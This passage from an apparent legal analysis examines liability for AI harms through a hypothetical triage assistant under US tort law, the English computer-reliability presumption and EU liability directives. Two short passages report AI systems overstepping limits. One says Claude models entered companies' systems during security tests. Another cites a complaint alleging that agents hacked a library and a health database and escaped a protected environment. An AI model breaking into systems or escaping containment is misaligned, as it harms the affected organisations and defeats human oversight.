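| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $10 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the developer is liable however careful it was, so a purely self-interested one chooses the basic regime, at a total cost of $60 million. Under negligence, if courts treat the advanced regime as reasonable care, it will choose that regime instead, because it can escape liability by spending $50 million. This supports Ramakrishnan's argument only up to a point, because if courts demanded the comprehensive regime, the developer would do better to spend $10 million on the basic one and risk bankruptcy. Yet the comprehensive regime is the best for society, since moving to it from the advanced one costs $150 million and avoids $800 million in expected harm. To deal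 with insolvency, Weil proposes requiring liability insurance and allowing punitive damages in smaller cases that could have been much worse.

Neither side's argument about catastrophes helps the triage patient much. Answering a clinic's telephone is not abnormally dangerous, so a frontier rule would apply to the developer at most. The Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would probably not apply even to the developer, because the vendor could have foreseen the harm.

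### Legislation and the American Law Institute

The Rhode Island bill and Ramakrishnan's first definition of a malfunction both compare the model's behaviour with a human's, but only Ramakrishnan's approach lets the developer argue that it was careful. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would avoid the dispute over whether software is a product by treating AI systems as products. It would also let people sue developers under federal law.

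Tran describes a wider set of proposals for moving the burden of proof away from claimants. Some would have courts presume that an AI system was defective unless its maker proved otherwise, and others would abandon fault altogether. Tran also discusses pooled compensation, modeled on the funds that pay people injured by vaccines. A patient claiming from such a fund would not have to prove breach but would still have to connect her injury to the AI.

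Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures target developers that avoid learning about the harms their models cause. A developer that lost a lawsuit would pay extra damages if it had failed to look for and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable if the developer had left out a safeguard that a comparable developer used and the omission was "plausibly" a but-for cause. This rule would relax the causation standard as well as the proof of breach.

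In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues against nearly all new legislation of this kind. He thinks statutes aimed at a particular technology tend to favour large incumbents, which help to write them, and to become outdated before anyone repeals them. He prefers general doctrines that judges develop case by case. A modest extension of res ipsa loquitur fits that preference better than a new liability act would. However, his claim that the common law is ready for AI would be more convincing if courts had decided more cases about it.

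The American Law Institute, which wrote both American versions of res ipsa loquitur, is now working on civil liability for AI. *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced the project in October 2024, with Mark Geistfeld of New York University leading it. According to the Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the project aims to draw principles for assigning responsibility from existing tort doctrines, and Ramakrishnan is among those involved. The Institute may later consider whether a more comprehensive approach is necessary, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Advisers and members discussed a draft on 26 June 2026, but the Institute shares its drafts only with members and participants. The finished principles will not bind any court, but judges often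 quote the Restatements, which aren't binding either.

Geistfeld's 2017 article on self-driving cars distinguished a car whose software breaks down from one that crashes while working as designed. The manufacturer would be strictly liable for the breakdown. For the other crash, its liability would depend largely on whether it had tested the whole fleet adequately and warned buyers of the remaining risk. The article suggested that a fleet at least twice as safe as conventional cars would be safe enough. By that standard, if a nurse gives 1 wrong answer in 1,000, the triage assistant could give at most 0.5. As sold, it gives 4 and fails. With Filter A it gives 0.5 and just passes, and the patient's wrong answer would then be weak evidence of carelessness by itself.

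### The English presumption that the computer was working

English courts also start from a presumption about machines, but it favours whoever relies on the machine. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes it as a presumption that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they used its output. Parliament repealed the section with effect from 2000, and the older common-law presumption, which courts had applied to devices such as speedometers, took its place. Baroness Kidron, moving an amendment recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*, said the presumption applies in both civil and criminal law.

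The presumption can be rebutted. The Expert Witness Institute explains that once someone shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the party relying on it must prove that it was.

The Post Office scandal shows how hard it can be to get that far. Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to Post Office branches, reported shortfalls when no money was missing. According to Mayer Brown (2025), more than 900 subpostmasters were reportedly convicted on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. That is a rise from about 8 a year to more than 50. Anyone who had compared those rates would have had good reason to suspect the software, because faults in a new system were far more likely than a sudden sixfold rise in dishonesty among subpostmasters. But each court saw only one defendant's accounts. Parliament quashed the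 convictions by statute in May 2024.

It is less clear that the presumption caused the injustice. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that, as far as its author knows, nobody ever cited the presumption in a case against a subpostmaster. Lee Castleton's civil case suggests how a subpostmaster could lose without it. In 2007 the High Court found that he owed the Post Office about £26,000, and the order to pay £321,000 in costs bankrupted him. As the Post Office's agent, he had to disprove accounts he had signed. He had no lawyer and no access to Fujitsu's records of known faults, and abolishing the presumption would not have given him those records.

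Someone suing over an AI system in England could face a similar problem. Suppose the vendor's log wrongly records a patient's "chest pain" as "just pain". The judge would start by assuming that the system had recorded her correctly, and she would need evidence that it might not have. The best evidence would be the audio. Without it, she would need complaints from other callers or the vendor's tests of its speech recognition, and the vendor holds both. In the House of Lords in March 2026, Kidron asked how someone harmed by a computer error could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

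The presumption also establishes less about a language model than about a speedometer. A speedometer that is working properly shows the right speed, but the triage assistant gave 4 wrong answers in every 1,000 even though nothing had broken. A vendor that relied on the presumption to show that its assistant gives good advice would be using it well beyond its purpose. *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (Mason, 2025) criticises applying the presumption to software generally, and PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on probabilistic AI in criminal justice, considers both section 69 and the presumption outdated. A court evaluating a system that is right most of the time needs its error rate on similar inputs, which neither rule requires anyone to provide.

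Reform has been slow. The ministry's call for evidence closed in April 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69. In March she proposed a milder amendment, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), that would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House that a letter from the minister described stricter rules in France, Germany and India, and that those countries' criminal courts were still functioning. Peers understood that the minister preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

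The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, discussed the subject on 1 May. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof, in every case with computer output, that the computer worked. That concern is reasonable, because almost every prosecution includes a phone record or a card payment. The committee approved a narrower change for ministers to discuss with the peers. According to its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026), this change was meant to encourage compliance with conditions that statutes already impose. The amendments that took effect on 5 October, in the committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), did not alter the part on hearsay, where the narrower change would go.

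All of this concerns criminal trials. In the March debate, Arbuthnot also asked the minister to pursue the Civil Procedure Rules, which would govern the patient's claim.

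## Disclosure orders and presumptions in European law

In September 2022 the European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, proposed two directives to help people injured by new technologies. A directive requires member states to change their national law. One would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. The other became law and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, whether or not they were careless. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Each would treat the triage patient differently if she had made her call in an EU country.

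### Fault under national law

The EU has no general law of negligence. Each of its 27 member states has its own rules on fault and causation, and under most of them the victim must prove that someone's wrongful act or omission caused the damage. In the explanatory text of its *AI Liability Directive* (2022), the European Commission argued that AI's complexity and opacity could make such proof so difficult or expensive that victims would give up.

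Some countries also demand stronger proof than England or the United States. A German judge must be convinced of a disputed fact firmly enough to silence reasonable doubt, even if some doubt remains. A 70 per cent chance that Filter A would have spared the patient her injury is enough in California or England but could easily be too low in Germany.

Many member states have nothing like American discovery. A German court can order a party to produce particular documents, but it won't let the patient search the vendor's files for a test report she doesn't know exists. German judges partly make up for this by expecting a defendant who alone knows the facts to answer in detail instead of just denying the claim. French courts can order evidence before a suit begins if the applicant has a legitimate reason. Ireland has broad discovery like England's.

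Courts also differ on trade secrets. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let a credit-rating company keep its scoring formula secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a telephone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that data protection law entitled her to an explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a company claiming secrecy must let a regulator or court weigh the claim. The triage patient could try to get a similar explanation of how the assistant used her words, but she would not learn from it what the vendor's managers knew.

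### The proposed AI Liability Directive

The proposal kept each country's definition of fault and standard of proof. It dealt with how to get the evidence and how to connect the fault to the AI's output.

Under Article 3, a court could have ordered the provider or professional user of a high-risk AI system to disclose relevant evidence about it. The patient could have applied for an order before suing if the company had already refused her request for the evidence. She would have needed enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court could have ordered only what was necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. It could also have ordered the company to preserve evidence.

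If a defendant disobeyed such an order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. A vendor that withheld its test report, for example, would have had to prove that its assistant was accurate enough.

Article 4 would have required courts to presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI's output if three conditions were met:

- the claimant had proved the fault, or the court had presumed it after a refusal to disclose, and the fault was a breach of a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred;
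- it was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the output;
- the claimant had proved that the output gave rise to the damage.

For providers of high-risk systems, only breaches of certain AI Act requirements counted as fault, namely those on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, security and the prompt correction of problems. Failure to keep logs did not count. The Commission explained that a failure to file certain documents could not normally be said to have influenced an output.

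The presumption covered only one of the three causal links in the triage case, the link between the vendor's carelessness and the bad advice. The patient would still have had to prove that the advice kept her at home and that the delay injured her.

The presumption could have changed the result if reasonable care required only Filter B. That filter stops 37.5 per cent of wrong answers, so on average figures the claimant loses under the but-for test. A judge might still have found it "reasonably likely" that leaving the filter out influenced the advice. The vendor would then have had to rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage. Showing that Filter B misses most errors would not be enough to prove that. But the proposal never defined "reasonably likely", and a judge could have decided that 37.5 per cent was too low.

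Under Article 4, the court also could not apply the presumption to a high-risk system if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain the evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. A vendor with a complete log could have argued that the claimant's expert only needed to run the saved reply through the filter. For any other AI system, the presumption applied only if the judge considered the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

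### Objections and withdrawal

The Commission received 233 responses to its consultation before it chose this design. Consumer organisations, academic institutions and citizens strongly supported making proof easier, and strict liability backed by compulsory insurance. Most businesses that responded thought strict liability disproportionate and warned against shifting the burden of proof completely. The Commission settled on presumptions that a defendant could rebut, with a review after five years to consider whether strict liability was needed.

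The compromise satisfied few people. In *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholar Cristina Frattone supports the proposal's aims but finds serious gaps. Terms such as "plausibility" and "excessive difficulty" were so vague that national courts could have applied them differently, and the text did not settle what counts as fault in an AI accident. It also seemed to exclude cases in which the AI only gave a recommendation and a person made the decision. If the triage assistant had advised a nurse, who then told the patient to wait, the directive might not have helped the patient, even though nurses may accept a system's advice without checking it.

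According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary in May 2025 and recommended rejecting it. In September 2024, a study for the Parliament had instead recommended extending the proposed rules to general-purpose AI and other software, which might have made them apply to the developer of the model behind the triage assistant.

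By the time the committee gave its opinion, the Commission had already announced, in February 2025, that it would withdraw the proposal, saying that it foresaw no agreement. The formal notice appeared on 6 October 2025, according to *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), a post on the blog of the European Association of Private International Law (EAPIL). The February announcement came shortly after the US vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Frattone accepts that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but points out that the proposal was already in difficulty.

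*EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (IPWatchdog, 2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, gave another reason for the withdrawal, arguing that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the member states. In 2022 the Commission had justified the directive as a way to prevent fragmentation. The directive had many undefined terms and would have left differences between countries, but withdrawing it left all 27 sets of national fault rules unchanged.

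The European Parliament took up the issue again on 22 October 2026. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela told members the Commission had supported the directive but national governments had been reluctant. He said the AI Act and the new product liability rules already covered some aspects of liability. But in an interview a few days earlier, Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had argued that fines under the Act can punish a company without compensating anyone it hurt.

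Socialist and Green members want the liability rules back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Benifei has the stronger argument where the triage patient is concerned, because a regulator's fine would not pay for her treatment or help her prove fault.

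### Liability for defects without fault

The European Union did adopt *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. The company that provides an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

Under the directive, as in an American strict liability claim, the patient has to prove a defect, damage and the causal link between them, but not negligence. The patient therefore doesn't need to show who approved the release or which safety engineer objected. The directive doesn't make negligence any easier to prove in claims that require it.

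A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers how the company presented the product, its foreseeable use, and whether the product can learn after sale. For a product meant to prevent harm, the court also considers whether it failed to do so. The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, give the example of a smoke alarm. A triage assistant sold to recognise emergencies is arguably similar. A recorded warning that the assistant makes mistakes would not make a defective one safe.

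The claimant still needs evidence of the error rate, because people can't expect an assistant never to be wrong. An error rate four times a nurse's would give her a strong argument that the assistant was defective.

The vendor's best argument may be that the directive doesn't cover bad advice, because information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader was hurt. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service unrelated to the paper it was printed on. The patient can reply that the software, not a person at the vendor, produced the advice she heard, and that the recitals expressly recognise that software can cause damage through its execution. Her argument seems stronger,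 but no court has decided the point under the new directive.

### Disclosure under Article 9

Once the patient has sued and presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must require the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The recording of her call and her hospital records should be enough to make the claim plausible. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and judges must consider confidentiality and trade secrets. They can restrict who sees a document, limit attendance at hearings or allow only redacted copies. They can also order the vendor to present technical evidence in an understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate, so it could not simply hand over a million lines of unlabelled data.

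Article 9 covers every kind of product, whereas the withdrawn proposal covered only evidence about high-risk AI. It is narrower in other ways, because it applies only to defendants in a suit that has already begun and does not let courts order the preservation of evidence. National law determines whether the claimant can get evidence earlier, from a company she has not sued, or before the vendor's automatic deletion destroys it. A defendant can also demand relevant evidence from her, which might include her telephone and the messages she sent that evening.

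### Presumptions under Article 10

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but requires courts to presume a defect or a causal link in certain circumstances. The defendant can rebut each presumption.

| What triggers the presumption | What the court presumes | In the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | The product was defective | The vendor withholds its pre-release test |
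| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to protect against the risk of this damage | The product was defective | The assistant lacks a safety feature that medical-device law requires |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use | The product was defective | Doubtful, as the vendor will say that occasional errors are normal |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage | Assistants that miss emergencies typically delay treatment |
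| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both | Proof would require explaining the model's inner workings |

The second row includes products that cannot log information the law requires them to record, so a missing log can count against the defendant. But the AI Act's logging duties have been postponed until at least December 2027, so an assistant sold in January 2027 could lack a log without breaching them.

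The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use, much like the one in the 1944 Coca-Cola case. The rule resembles res ipsa loquitur, but it presumes a defect rather than carelessness, and the judge has to apply it. For most language models, it will probably be most useful when the output is bizarre. It will probably help less with advice to wait until morning, which a working assistant sometimes gives.

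The rule in the last row was written with AI in mind. The recitals name machine learning as a source of complexity and give the example of a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. She must argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she need not prove the difficulty or explain how the system's characteristics create it. She must then show that the defect or causal link is "likely". The directive doesn't define that word, but the recitals contrast it with the high degree of probability that national courts often require. In Germany, therefore, a 70 per cent chance might be enough under Article 10 but too little in a negligence suit, while a 30 per cent chance would probably fail in both.

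The presumption about typical damage could help her more. It covers every causal step from the defect to the injury, including her decision to stay at home and the progress of the clot. The withdrawn proposal would have left her to prove both. The vendor could still try to rebut the presumption by calling a doctor to show that the damage was done before she telephoned.

The manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time. A vendor that measured 4 errors in 1,000 before release can hardly argue that. The manufacturer also usually cannot escape liability by proving that the defect arose after the sale if a software update within its control caused it.

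### Who and what falls outside

The directive's most important omission in the triage case is the clinic. The directive makes manufacturers, importers and some others in the supply chain liable, but not an organisation merely for using a product. The clinic would become a manufacturer if it built the assistant for its own use, presented itself as the maker by putting its name on it, or substantially modified it and put it back into service. Otherwise the patient can sue the clinic only under national law.

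She can sue the developer if its model counts as a defective component that made the assistant defective. The developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the assistant's design or from the vendor's instructions. If both companies are liable, she can recover the full amount from either one. The vendor would owe her the same amount even if a nurse had carelessly failed to correct the advice.

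Only natural persons can claim, though an insurer that has paid for the patient's treatment can take over her claim. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination aren't enough on their own for a claim. A consumer defrauded by a sales chatbot or a job applicant rejected by biased software would have to claim under another law.

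Products put on the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. (The new directive originally applied to products marketed "after 9 December", but a correction in May 2026 changed the date to 8 December.) A later update can bring an older assistant under the new rules if it counts as a substantial modification, for example by creating a hazard not foreseen in the original risk assessment. Replacing the underlying model in 2027 might qualify, but correcting a few phrases would not.

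Harm during development is another gap, because a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The companies whose systems Claude models entered during security tests would have trouble claiming for that reason, and also because they are companies rather than individuals. Jahangir (2026) writes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that such incidents have intensified the debate over responsibility for harm during testing. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, wants a new liability act to cover testing and development.

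All of these claimants have to rely on national law, which the directive preserves for claims that rest on something other than a product's defect. That wording could matter in Germany, where courts since a 1968 case about contaminated poultry vaccine have made a manufacturer disprove its own fault once the claimant shows that a defect originating with it caused the harm. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes it as unsettled whether claimants can still use German fault liability alongside the directive. If they cannot, a company suing over damaged business property would have the most to lose, because the directive does not compensate that damage.

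### What the patient would have to prove

| | National fault law | Withdrawn AI Liability Directive | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | She proves it | She proves it, unless the defendant disobeys a disclosure order | Not needed, but she must prove a defect or trigger a presumption |
| The fault or defect led to the bad advice | She proves it | Presumed if reasonably likely | Presumed if the injury is typical of the defect, or if proof is excessively difficult and the link is likely |
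| The advice kept her at home and the delay injured her | She proves it | She proves it | Covered by the same presumptions |
| Damage | She proves it | She proves it | She proves it |
| Whom she can sue | Clinic, vendor or developer | Clinic, vendor or developer | Vendor, and the developer if its model was defective |
| Access to evidence | Depends on the country | Court order, possibly before suing | Court order against a defendant, after suing |

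The patient should sue the vendor under the Product Liability Directive if it sold the assistant in 2027. The test report would be her most useful document, as it is in an American negligence suit, but she would use it to show that the assistant was unsafe, not that somebody knew it was. She would not need an expert on what careful vendors do. She would still rely on her doctor and her expert on the assistant's error rate, because the vendor would try to rebut any presumption with its own tests and medical evidence.

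To succeed against the clinic, she would have to prove under national law that a careful clinic would have kept the assistant off urgent calls or had a nurse check them. Complaints from staff would be the obvious evidence. The AI Act may help a judge decide what care the clinic should have taken, as Frattone notes, though it gives her no right to compensation. German medical law could also help her with causation, because courts presume that a treatment error caused the injury if the error is gross, meaning that a doctor simply should not make it, and is generally capable of causing that injury. Ignoring repeated warnings about missed emergencies might count as a gross error, but relying on a reputable vendor's assurances probably would not.

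The patient could lose this claim and still recover in full from the vendor. However, she may not be paid if the vendor is bankrupt and uninsured, because the directive lets countries set up compensation schemes for such cases but doesn't require them to. She would then have to show either that the developer's model was defective or that the clinic was careless.

### National laws so far

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In late June, Faegre Drinker found that only Hungary had finished, and listed thirteen countries, including France, Spain and Poland, that had made no significant progress. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* counted Poland and Lithuania among the countries with published drafts that month, so the lists are not entirely reliable. Both firms, however, found that most countries were far from a finished law.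 The directive does not apply in Great Britain, but Northern Ireland is due to implement it.

The Danish and Finnish drafts already differ on disclosure, according to Inside Privacy, the law firm Covington's blog, although the directive was supposed to produce the same rules everywhere. Denmark would let courts order a defendant to create new documents by compiling or organising information it already has. Finland would let courts decide only how a defendant presents existing evidence, and would rule out fines and enforcement by bailiffs. Suppose the triage vendor's test report gives one overall error rate, with no separate figure for callers with chest pain. A Danish judge could order the vendor to produce that figure from its raw results, but a Finnish judge apparently could not. The Finnish patient would have to obtain the raw results and pay an expert to sort them.

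Other provisions of the Finnish draft favour claimants more. It omits the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, and both Finland and Sweden drop the word "excessive" from the test for difficulty of proof. A claimant in either country might therefore trigger the presumption by showing ordinary difficulty, which nearly anyone suing over a language model could do. Jones Day reports that Sweden regards the presumptions as in effect reversing the burden of proof, although according to the recitals the aim is to avoid a reversal. The EU's Court of Justice will probably have to decide how far a country can go in helping claimants.

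Claimants would be hurt most if a country missed the deadline for passing the directive into national law. A directive binds governments, so a patient in that country could not enforce it directly against a private vendor. Judges must interpret existing national law to match the directive as far as the wording of that law allows, and the patient may be able to sue the government for losses caused by its delay. Until the country acts, she may have to argue her case under a product liability law from the 1980s or prove that someone was negligent.

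## How a defendant shows that it took reasonable care

A company sued in negligence does not have to prove that it was careful, because the plaintiff normally carries the burden of persuasion. It will usually try anyway, since jurors will want to know what it did to prevent the harm. OpenAI won *Walters* partly because it had evidence of its efforts to reduce errors. By contrast, when a customer complained that Air Canada's website chatbot had misinformed him about bereavement fares, a British Columbia tribunal found in 2024 that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of the system.

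### The defence file

The most persuasive evidence of care is what staff wrote while they were deciding, because jurors will distrust reasons first given after the lawsuit was filed.

| Record | What the triage vendor can prove with it | How the patient's lawyer will attack it |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan and results | It looked for missed emergencies before release | The plan had few chest-pain messages, or staff tested an older version |
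| Release decision | A named manager weighed the error rate against the benefits | The approval came before the results |
| Safeguards considered and rejected | It knew each filter's price, effect and false-alarm rate | The file prices the filters but not the injuries |
| Monitoring | Staff read a sample of calls every week | Reading 50 calls a week would turn up a wrong answer less than one week in five |
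| Response to incidents | Each complaint led to an inquiry and, where necessary, a fix | Staff closed complaints without changing anything |
| Outside review | People with no stake in the launch checked the tests | The reviewer saw only what the vendor chose to show, or the vendor ignored the advice |

A record of disagreement can help the vendor. If a tester asked for more chest-pain messages, and the file shows that the vendor added them or recorded its reasons for not doing so, jurors can see that someone with authority considered the danger. A file with no objections may only show that staff had learned not to write them down.

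### Justifying 4 errors in 1,000

The vendor has to defend both releasing the assistant and leaving out a filter, and evidence that supports the release may not justify leaving out the filter. Suppose the clinic's evening line used to play a recording that told callers to ring back in the morning, and a study found that 20 in 1,000 callers with urgent symptoms then wrongly stayed at home. With the assistant, 3,200 fewer people a year make that mistake. This is a good reason to release the assistant, but it doesn't justify leaving out Filter A, which would have stopped 700 of the remaining 800 wrong answers for $400,000.

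The vendor's best reason for not using a filter would be false alarms. Suppose that it tested Filter A on 2,000 ordinary messages before release, and the filter wrongly sent 100 callers to hospital. At that rate, 10,000 people a year would make needless trips. The trips would cost $4 million at $400 each, more than the $3.5 million of harm that the filter would prevent. The vendor would also need test results showing too many false alarms from Filter B, which stops being worthwhile at about 3,500 needless trips a year, or 1.75 per cent of messages.

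It is harder to document that injuries are rare. Their rarity justifies omitting both filters only if fewer than about 1 wrong answer in 300 leads to an injury. To show this by the rule of three, the vendor would have to follow up about 900 callers who got wrong answers and find no injuries. The assistant gives only 800 wrong answers a year, so the vendor could not have had that evidence before release and would have to rely on studies of other telephone services. Uncertainty about the rate still helps the vendor at trial, because the patient has to prove that injuries were common enough to justify a filter.

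A defendant may find it hardest to justify leaving out the cheapest precaution. If 2,000 callers a year report chest pain with breathlessness, and a nurse's time costs $25 a call, passing them all to a nurse costs $50,000 a year. The rule pays for itself if it prevents one injury every two years. The vendor's defence would be weaker if its records showed that it had analysed two expensive filters but never mentioned this rule.

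### Compliance as a defence

Compliance with a statute is evidence of care, but under both the second and third Restatements a jury may still find that a reasonable company would have done more. Compliance protects a company more fully where federal law displaces state negligence claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal law generally displaces such claims for medical devices that have passed the Food and Drug Administration's full premarket approval. In 1996 the Court had let claims proceed over a device that the agency had cleared by a quicker route, mainly for its similarity to one already on sale. A triage assistant that counted as a device would probably not go through full approval, so the vendor could use the agency's clearance as evidence of care, but the clearance would not block a negligence claim.

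Voluntary standards help a defendant most when they address the risk that caused the injury. A certificate for general risk management does not show that anyone tested chest-pain messages. Ramakrishnan still sees practical value in a rule that rewards good practice. Under negligence, but not under strict liability, a company's general counsel can tell its leaders that meeting or exceeding best practice for testing and safeguards will give them some protection from ruinous damages.

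A company's compliance with its own safety framework is weaker evidence of reasonable care, because the company chose the terms. But departing from the framework suggests that the company ignored a danger it had already identified. California's SB 53 also requires the largest developers to comply with the frameworks they publish and forbids them to make materially false statements about their compliance.

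A defendant's best protection is a procedure, written in advance, for making exceptions to its own policy. Suppose the triage vendor's policy allowed no more than 1 error in 1,000, and its assistant exceeded that rate. The vendor would look careful if it had issued a dated waiver that limited the assistant to one clinic and had a nurse check every urgent call for the first month. Launching at every clinic without a waiver would look like indifference.

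### Unforeseeable behaviour

A defendant can also argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model did. *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an analysis of a California bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, warns that autonomous systems can behave in ways their developers could not foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply ideas such as foreseeability to them. The defence fails if the kind of harm was foreseeable, as it was for the triage vendor, which had measured it. A vendor with a better case would use its test plan to show how widely it had searched without finding the fault. If it never tested chest-pain messages, it can't claim that those tests would have found nothing.

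Publicity about earlier incidents makes it harder for any developer to argue that it could not have foreseen a similar one. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in San Francisco for four non-profit groups, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies as defendants. It alleges that AI agents acting without human control tried to hack a university's digital library and got into an Australian government health database, and that OpenAI took days to discover that hundreds of its agents had escaped a protected environment. The groups want a court order, not damages, so they need not prove that anyone's negligence injured them. Even if they lose, the next developer whose agent breaks into a computer system will find it hard to call the event unforeseeable.

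### "The AI did it"

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants from making the related argument that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, the statute applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so in the triage case it covers the developer, the vendor and the clinic.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of any other person or entity. OpenAI's position in *Raine* fits within those limits because it is an argument about causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT".

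The statute may also protect the plaintiff's damages. The law does not treat an AI system as a person or entity, so a jury should not assign it a share of the fault. Each California defendant owes only its own share of the damages for pain. If a jury blamed the assistant for half of the triage patient's injury, she might lose $100,000 of a $200,000 award for pain, because she could not collect the assistant's share from anyone.

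AB 316 probably changes little else. According to the California Legislature's analysis, nobody had tested the autonomy defence in court, and AI companies had instead relied on free speech, Section 230 and gaps in the plaintiff's proof. Air Canada made a similar argument when it suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected it.

No court appears to have applied the statute yet. An early dispute may involve a defendant that argues it could not have foreseen what its model did. The statute permits that argument, but the evidence for it may also support the barred argument that the model acted on its own. A judge could let the triage vendor prove that its assistant had transferred chest-pain callers correctly in 10,000 tests, but stop its lawyer from telling jurors that the assistant chose to disobey.

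### Fixes made after the injury

Under *Rule 407* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot use a later safety measure to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning if the measure would have made her injury less likely. The committee that drafted the rule reasoned that a fix is not an admission of fault, citing an English judge who in 1869 denied that learning from experience proves earlier foolishness. It put more weight on a second reason, that companies should not have to fear that improving safety will help prove a case against them.

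A plaintiff may use the fix for purposes other than proving negligence, such as contradicting a witness or, if the defendant disputes the point, proving that a precaution was feasible. The triage vendor can usually keep the jury from hearing about a filter it bought after the call by conceding that it could have bought the filter earlier and arguing only that the filter was not worth the cost.

In *Benavides*, Tesla described its technology as state of the art, which left feasibility in dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine* therefore let the plaintiffs use a December 2023 Autopilot recall to show that a precaution was feasible. The judge refused to admit other later changes as proof of fault, but said that evidence that Tesla knew about a defect and failed to act could support punitive damages. The feasibility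 ruling is open to question, since a recall in 2023 is weak proof of what engineers could have done before a crash in April 2019. With AI, the same problem will arise over shorter periods, because a filter that works in December may depend on a model that did not exist in March.

The timing of each change also matters when updates are frequent. A vendor that updates its assistant every three weeks will have changed it twice before a patient sees a lawyer in the seventh week after the harm.

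| Change to the assistant | Can the patient use it to prove negligence? |
|---|---|
| Released before her call, perhaps to other clinics | Yes |
| Planned before her call but released afterwards | The plan, yes; the release, probably not |
| Released after her call but before the vendor knew of her injury | Courts disagree |
| Released after the vendor knew | No |
| Made by the developer, when she sues only the vendor | Usually, in federal court |

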